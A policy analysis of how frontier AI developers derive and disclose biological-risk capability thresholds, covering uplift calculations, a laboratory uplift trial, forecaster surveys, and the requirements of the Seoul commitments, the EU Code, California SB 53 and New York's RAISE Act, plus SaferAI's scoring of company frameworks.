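The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) focuses on the evidence needed to tell whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. The Forum advises developers not to rely on one test, because a single result is unlikely to give a clear answer. It recommends testing whether a model helps with several of the obstacles an attacker would face, including obtaining materials, correcting faulty protocols and releasing the weapon. A model that helps with only one of these may not make an attack much more likely.

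This advice is sensible, but it makes a threshold harder to trace unless developers also say how they combine the results. The Forum, the industry's own body, agrees that the last step of the derivation is missing. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is sufficient, and it lists the relationship between test performance and risk as an open question.

### A worked limit on uplift

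The 2025 forecasts are enough for a simple derivation if somebody supplies a risk tolerance. The two tolerances below are illustrative and reuse figures from the survey, whose participants predicted risks but didn't say they found them acceptable.

Suppose the harm is a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and the baseline risk is 0.3% a year. Suppose also that AI multiplies the chance that an attempt succeeds and changes nothing else. The highest permitted uplift is then

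permitted uplift = tolerated risk ÷ baseline risk.

This is the formula from the first section, except that the tolerance now covers the total risk instead of only the risk AI adds.

- With a tolerance of 0.4% a year, the permitted uplift is 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or 1.33 times.
- With a tolerance of 1.5% a year, it is 1.5 ÷ 0.3, or 5 times.

Over ten years, the first tolerance allows about a 4% chance of such an epidemic and the second about 14%. People could reasonably argue about either figure without knowing any virology.

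AI might also lead more people to make attempts. If the number of attempts doubled, the limit of 5 would fall to 2.5. The limit of 1.33 would fall to 0.67, which no helpful model could meet, because the extra attempts alone would push the risk above 0.4%. Righetti's calculation includes a similar effect, because Righetti assumes that capable graduates would be twice as likely to make an attempt.

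The result of 5 equals Anthropic's upper cutoff, but this doesn't show how Anthropic or any other developer arrived at its figure. Anthropic had published its cutoffs before this survey came out, and many other pairs of tolerance and baseline also give 5.

A much stricter tolerance would make the derivation useless in practice. Limits in other industries for accidents that kill 1,000 people start at about one in a million per year. If AI could add only that much to a baseline of 0.3%, the permitted uplift would be a factor of 1.0003. No experiment could detect so small an effect, so anyone who wanted such a strict limit would have to rely on safeguards rather than uplift tests.

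### Whether test scores predict success in a laboratory

The derivation so far gives a limit on real-world uplift, but a developer still has to decide which test result corresponds to that limit. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

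The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The clearest benefit was in growing human cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it.

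If the estimate for a typical task measured real-world uplift, its interval could be compared with the limits from the worked example. The whole interval is below 5, so the models would pass under the looser tolerance. The limits of 1.33 and 2.5 are inside the interval, so the trial couldn't show whether the models met them. To reliably distinguish an uplift of 1.33 from no uplift on the main outcome, researchers would need roughly 2,300 people in each group, about 30 times as many as took part. A company that adopts a strict tolerance may therefore be unable to test against it.

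The trial is more informative about a threshold stated in percentage points. Righetti's first threshold requires an increase of 10 points in the share of graduates who can make a virus. In the trial, the share was 1.4 points lower with AI, and a rough 95% interval extends only to about 7 points higher. The comparison isn't exact, because most participants were undergraduates and the virus was harmless. But it suggests that developers could test a threshold like Righetti's with a few hundred people.

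Tests on a computer have found much larger uplift than the laboratory estimate. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and over 17% with it. The paper reports an uplift of 4.16 times, which appears to be a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. Either figure would exceed a limit of 2.5, while the central estimate from the laboratory is well below it. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on which kind of test the developer chooses.

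Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading, since both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial offers only limited reassurance. It used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Four in ten of the participants who had AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

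### How much of the risk responds to uplift

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. The median forecaster expected 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it to complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. This is a problem for any derivation that relies on expert judgement for its last step, because a developer would naturally ask virologists how test scores translate into laboratory success.

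The same survey provides a check on the worked example's assumption that an uplift of 5 multiplies the whole risk by 5. Parry and colleagues asked participants to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. The median forecast for a major outbreak rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

This result would follow if only a third of the baseline risk depended on how well novices do in a laboratory. The rest could come from accidents, which the survey's definition includes, or from skilled people who don't need the help. For a success rate of 50%, the same assumption predicts a risk of 1.2%, close to the median forecast of 1.3%. It would also raise the permitted uplift from 1.33 to 2 for a tolerance of 0.4%, and from 5 to 13 for a tolerance of 1.5%.

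### The objection that the numbers are false precision

A critic could object that a limit of "1.33" or "5" looks scientific but depends on guesses, and the forecasts strongly support this objection. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The table shows the permitted uplift for several of the survey's baselines, calculated with the simple formula.

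| Baseline risk per year | Limit if 0.4% is tolerated | Limit if 1.5% is tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (a quarter of forecasters were at or below this) | 80 times | 300 times |
| 0.2% (median after the trial) | 2 times | 7.5 times |
| 0.3% (median before the trial) | 1.33 times | 5 times |
| 1% (a quarter were at or above this) | None; the baseline is already too high | 1.5 times |

These numbers also come from a small group of people whose work overlaps. Luca Righetti is an author of the 2025 forecasting study, the GovAI report and the laboratory trial, and Bridget Williams worked on both forecasting surveys. Similar results from these projects are therefore weaker confirmation than similar results from separate teams would be. Forecasters agreed more closely after seeing the trial results and one another's answers, but they could have converged on a wrong number.

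Nobody can validate the most important estimates, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. When forecasts could be checked against results, they were often wrong. Forecasters overestimated how well AI would do in the laboratory and underestimated how well it would do on the virology test.

Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with qualitative assessments alone. Raman and colleagues, like Campos and colleagues, note that capability thresholds can include an implicit risk tolerance. Leaving out the number doesn't remove the uncertainty about how many people will attempt an attack or how often they will succeed.

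This reply justifies publishing the estimates, but not treating 5 as a firm limit. A company could also abuse a published calculation by choosing whichever baseline permits the model it wants to release. It would be safer to publish the whole range and use the cautious end unless better evidence rules it out, as the FAA expects of aircraft manufacturers that can't validate an assumption. With a tolerance of 1.5% and the baselines in the table, the limit would be 1.5 times.

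Each column of the table varies by a factor of 200 solely because forecasters disagree about the baseline, which depends on how many people would attempt such an attack, how often they would succeed without AI, and how often laboratories have accidents. Better intelligence and accident records would help most because they could narrow that range, which further tests of AI models couldn't do.

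## The duty to explain thresholds, and what reviewers found

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to explain how they had chosen their thresholds. The European Union, California and New York have since written rules about thresholds. Some of these texts require reasons and others require only a description of the company's approach, so a developer may be able to comply without making its thresholds traceable.

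### The promise made in Seoul

In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The companies should provide "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" and specific examples of intolerable situations. They should also seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate".

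This requires a reason but not a full derivation. A company could write that it consulted a dozen experts and most found a certain capability worrying. That would explain how it decided, but not how much harm it accepts. The word "intolerable" arguably implies a stricter requirement, since nobody can identify an intolerable risk without some idea of what is tolerable.

No authority can enforce the promise. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments and was told that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The UK Government says more companies had signed by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organisation SaferAI, lists twelve signatories that published a framework and six that didn't, including Mistral AI and Zhipu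 AI.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers thresholds. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

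The Code comes much closer than the Seoul text to requiring a derivation. Each company must define and justify its criteria, usually a set of capability tiers, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must also justify how using the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

| Step | What the Code requires | What a company can still leave vague |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity definition | An estimate of how severe the harm would be | The number of deaths or amount of damage; "high" is enough |
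| 2. Tolerated probability or frequency | Criteria for acceptable risk, with a justification | The probability itself, because capability tiers can serve as the criteria |
| 3. Threat scenario and baseline | Scenarios for each risk, and information from outside the company's own tests | The baseline against which to measure added risk |
| 4. Effect of the capability on risk | Up-to-date risk modelling and an estimate of probability | The figure; "unlikely" is enough |
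| 5. Capability level and safety margin | Measurable tiers, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, and a margin | How large an "appropriate" margin is |
| 6. Test score | Test results, scoring methods and comparisons with people | Whether a "measurable" tier needs a score fixed in advance |

The Code's permission to use words instead of numbers matters most. One of its example risk estimates combines the probability "unlikely" with the impact "high". A company could write that an attack using its model is unlikely, that the impact would be high, and that it accepts risks in this category. This would address severity, probability and tolerance, but "unlikely" leaves as much room for disagreement as Anthropic's "very low".

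A company could also argue in a circle by defining acceptable risk as the risk from any model below its top tier, then citing a model's place below that tier as proof that its risk is acceptable. The duty to justify the tiers should prevent this, but only if the regulator insists on an independent reason for them.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code lets companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must fix their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release. If they revise the framework, they must record how and why in a changelog, with a version number and a date. These requirements cover much of the administrative detail needed to trace how a threshold was derived.

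Most of the reasoning goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies must send the Office their complete framework within five business days of approving it. For each model, they must also submit a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may remove details to protect security or commercial secrets. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are law, and the Commission enforces them.

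### What California and New York require

*California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. These developers must publish a framework describing how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company could probably comply by writing that its safety team sets thresholds after studying possible threats and reviews them every year.

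When a company makes a material change to its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. If a framework included an uplift limit of 2.8 and the company raised it to 4, the company would probably have to justify the increase, even though it would never have had to justify the original limit.

The legislature supplied two of the missing pieces. It wrote the severity definition that xAI later adopted, with its limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage. It also excluded risks from information that people could find in similar form outside an AI model, which is in effect a baseline without AI. SB 53 specifies only that a risk must be "foreseeable and material", without setting a tolerance for how probable a catastrophe may be.

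Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest. The Attorney General can act against a developer that ignores its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company would therefore take a legal risk if it attributed a threshold to an analysis it never did. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report violations.

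Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A reader might therefore learn that a calculation exists even if the calculation itself is redacted.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but requires a framework that describes "in detail" how a developer handles its thresholds. The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

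New York may eventually require more than California. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department might use this power to define "in detail", for instance by requiring developers to give the source of every number. Developers must also file a disclosure statement with the department, but the Act requires it to list owners, addresses and contacts, not thresholds.

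| Text | What a developer must provide | Who sees it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A reason: how it decided on its thresholds | The public, through published frameworks | Nobody |
| EU Code | A justification covering most steps of a derivation, without required numbers | The AI Office in full; the public in summary | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| SB 53 | A description of its approach, and reasons for material changes | The public, with redactions | California's Attorney General |
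| RAISE Act | A detailed description, and reasons for material changes | The public, with redactions | New York's Attorney General, and the financial services department for filings |

### What developers have published in response

Two developers have written separate documents for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI assessed the company's existing policy instead because that policy was more comprehensive. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

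Other companies have adopted the regulators' vocabulary. xAI's framework of June 2026 uses the Code's terms acceptance criteria, safety margin and risk tiers. Google DeepMind called its 217-page document on Gemini 4 Argon a "Safety & Security Report", which is close to the Code's name for the required document, "Safety and Security Model Report".

Regulators may have seen reasoning that the public hasn't. If OpenAI and xAI follow the Code, the reports they send to the AI Office should include their unpublished estimates of the probability of harm. Searches found no public account of what companies have filed there, or of any request by the AI Office for a better justification. In California, the first annual report on safety incidents is due in January 2027, but it won't cover how companies chose their thresholds.

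### Whether it is enough to show a regulator

A confidential derivation would be a real improvement on none. The AI Office could check the arithmetic, compare companies and object to weak assumptions without giving attackers a list of promising methods. If it could trace a threshold back to a risk tolerance, the threshold would be traceable by someone outside the company, though not by the public.

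But the public can't tell whether this has happened. A company's file might include a probability distribution with a source for every input, or only words such as "unlikely" and "high". The Code permits both. Anthropic's public doubts about quantifying biological risk suggest that at least some files are closer to the second kind.

The review also depends on the AI Office having enough capable staff. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter praised the office's staff but said they were few and constantly facing urgent deadlines. They recommended expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. A small team that receives several reports as long as the one on Argon may have little time to question where a cutoff came from.

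The AI Office could reassure the public without revealing anything dangerous. It could announce how many companies had given it a numerical risk tolerance, and whether it had traced each threshold to one. Companies could also publish the harmless parts of their derivations.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Outside reviewers can't see the confidential files, so they have to work from public documents. In the most detailed review, SaferAI's researchers scored each of twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. For every score, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

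Each score is one of seven values from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention a practice, 10% for a minimal reference, 25% for limited information, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 75% or more for substantial detail. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

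The overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. But the overall score is a poor guide to whether anyone can trace a company's thresholds. Anthropic came first mainly because of its governance and its treatment of risks, while OpenAI and Meta scored higher in risk analysis and evaluation, which covers tolerances and thresholds.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining a risk tolerance |
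|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | Below 10% |

SaferAI scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and even these scores are generous by the definitions used here. It gives credit for a "qualitative" tolerance, which can be a description of an outcome to prevent. On that criterion, Meta got 75% for its list of catastrophic outcomes and xAI got 50% for its figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion, though both define only severity. No company met the criterion that asks for severity and probability together, and none scored above 10% on it.

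No company documented how it had set its tolerance either. Every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on the tolerance and for justifying departures from industry norms, except that Google DeepMind scored 10% on outside guidance for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums.

The highest score on grounding thresholds in risk modelling was 50%, also for Google DeepMind. This criterion measures whether a company shows that its capability thresholds, combined with its safeguards, keep risk below its tolerance. Google DeepMind earned the score largely for its argument about theft, which supports its choice of safeguards but not its capability levels, so the score is too high as a measure of how traceable those levels are. OpenAI and Meta each scored 25%, and half the companies scored 10% or less.

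Companies couldn't solve this problem by copying one another, because none of them has published a good example of the missing steps. SaferAI calculated that a framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas.

### How much the scores can support

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another first scored governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency. SaferAI also discloses that it helped the technology company G42 write its framework, which came third.

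The SaferAI study takes its criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also co-wrote the study. A low score therefore partly measures how far a company is from a proposal by some of its reviewers. Other reviewers have produced quite different rankings. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. SaferAI attributes the difference to its narrow focus on what frameworks commit companies to do, whereas other reviewers also consider published research and reports on particular models.

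At least one of the study's findings is hard to reconcile with the frameworks. SaferAI reports that no company specified a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. But xAI's 2025 limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions looks like that kind of threshold. The researchers may have had a reason to discount it or may have missed it.

These problems affect the percentages more than the central finding. Reviewers can disagree about whether Meta deserves 22% or 30% for defining a tolerance, but anyone can read the twelve documents and check whether any framework combines a level of harm with an accepted probability.

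The study also has two limits that no change to the scoring would remove. First, it covers what companies wrote, and they may do more or less in practice. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, despite a commitment to share its test results. Second, the study checks whether a framework includes a practice without judging how good the practice is, so a company could score well with clearly defined thresholds that are far too high.

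Some of the scores are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have replaced their frameworks since the assessment. Meta would probably gain points for its new test scores, and xAI would lose some for removing its figures. Google DeepMind lost credit for declining to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, but it has since added some. None of the four companies states in its new framework what probability of harm it accepts, so the central finding still holds for them.

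### Proposals for better reporting

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader than SaferAI's study, with 33 indicators in six areas. One of its reviewers in 2025 similarly wrote that companies usually leave out the reasoning that connects an evaluation to the risk. This gap matters more now because developers publish many more test results than they did a few years ago. A reader can find dozens of scores in a 200-page report without learning which of them would have changed the decision to release the model.

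STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, is meant to make such results easier to interpret. A common standard could require every developer to report basic details such as the range of possible scores, which Anthropic omitted when reporting its 2025 trial. This would mainly help with the last of the six steps. Even a perfectly reported test needs a cutoff, and a reporting standard doesn't establish how much risk that cutoff should allow.

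The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has called on developers to go beyond clearer test reports and quantify their beliefs about the risks. A developer would then have to say how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, which can't be read from benchmark scores. The objection about false precision applies to these numbers as much as to the outside forecasts, but a developer could publish a wide range.

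### Who should set the tolerance

The Frontier Model Forum's view that choosing a risk tolerance requires public debate gives developers a principled reply to the demand for one. A company that announced an acceptable number of deaths would be deciding for people who never agreed to it, and its number might become the industry standard simply because it came first.

Many of the developers' critics agree that companies shouldn't have the final say, and governments have accepted some responsibility. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The laws and codes that followed don't set an acceptable level of risk. The EU lets each company choose its own, and California and New York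 define the harm but not its acceptable probability.

This explains why there is no agreed risk tolerance, but not why a company won't disclose the one it is using in the meantime. A company can't settle alone how much risk the public should accept, because that is a question of values, but it can state how much risk it currently accepts in its own decisions. For example, it could write, "Until a government sets a limit, we treat a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable."

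Publishing that figure would also make the public decision easier. Suppose a company's uplift limit is 2.8 and follows the simple formula from the first section. If a government chose a tolerance ten times stricter than the company's, the limit would fall to about 1.2. If it chose one twice as lenient, the limit would rise to 4.6. Outsiders can't tell which of these changes a proposed law would require unless they know the company's current tolerance.

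The reply also doesn't apply to estimates of risk. How likely an attack is, and how much a model adds to that likelihood, are factual questions, even if they are hard to answer. A company can let society decide how much risk to tolerate and still publish its estimates, which society would need to make that decision.

Some developers may have no numerical risk tolerance to disclose. If senior staff weigh the evidence and reach a verdict without discussing a probability, any number they published afterwards would be invented. Having no number is legitimate, but the company should say that it has none, because a phrase such as "acceptable levels" suggests that someone has worked out the levels. The company could also describe the cases its staff found hardest and what they decided.

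Developers who want society to decide how much risk to accept could also do more to consult it. The Seoul commitments call for input from home governments, yet SaferAI found almost no sign in the frameworks that companies had sought outside advice on this question. A company could present three possible risk tolerances to a panel of citizens or a legislative committee, explain which capability threshold each would imply, and publish the response.

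Companies may stay silent more from fear of legal trouble than from respect for public debate. California can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, and a precise limit is much easier to break than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The law may therefore encourage vague frameworks. xAI removed its numerical limits less than a year after the law passed, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may expose companies to lawsuits, but regards this as part of being accountable. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to state a tolerance, so that publishing one does not expose a company to more legal risk than its competitors.
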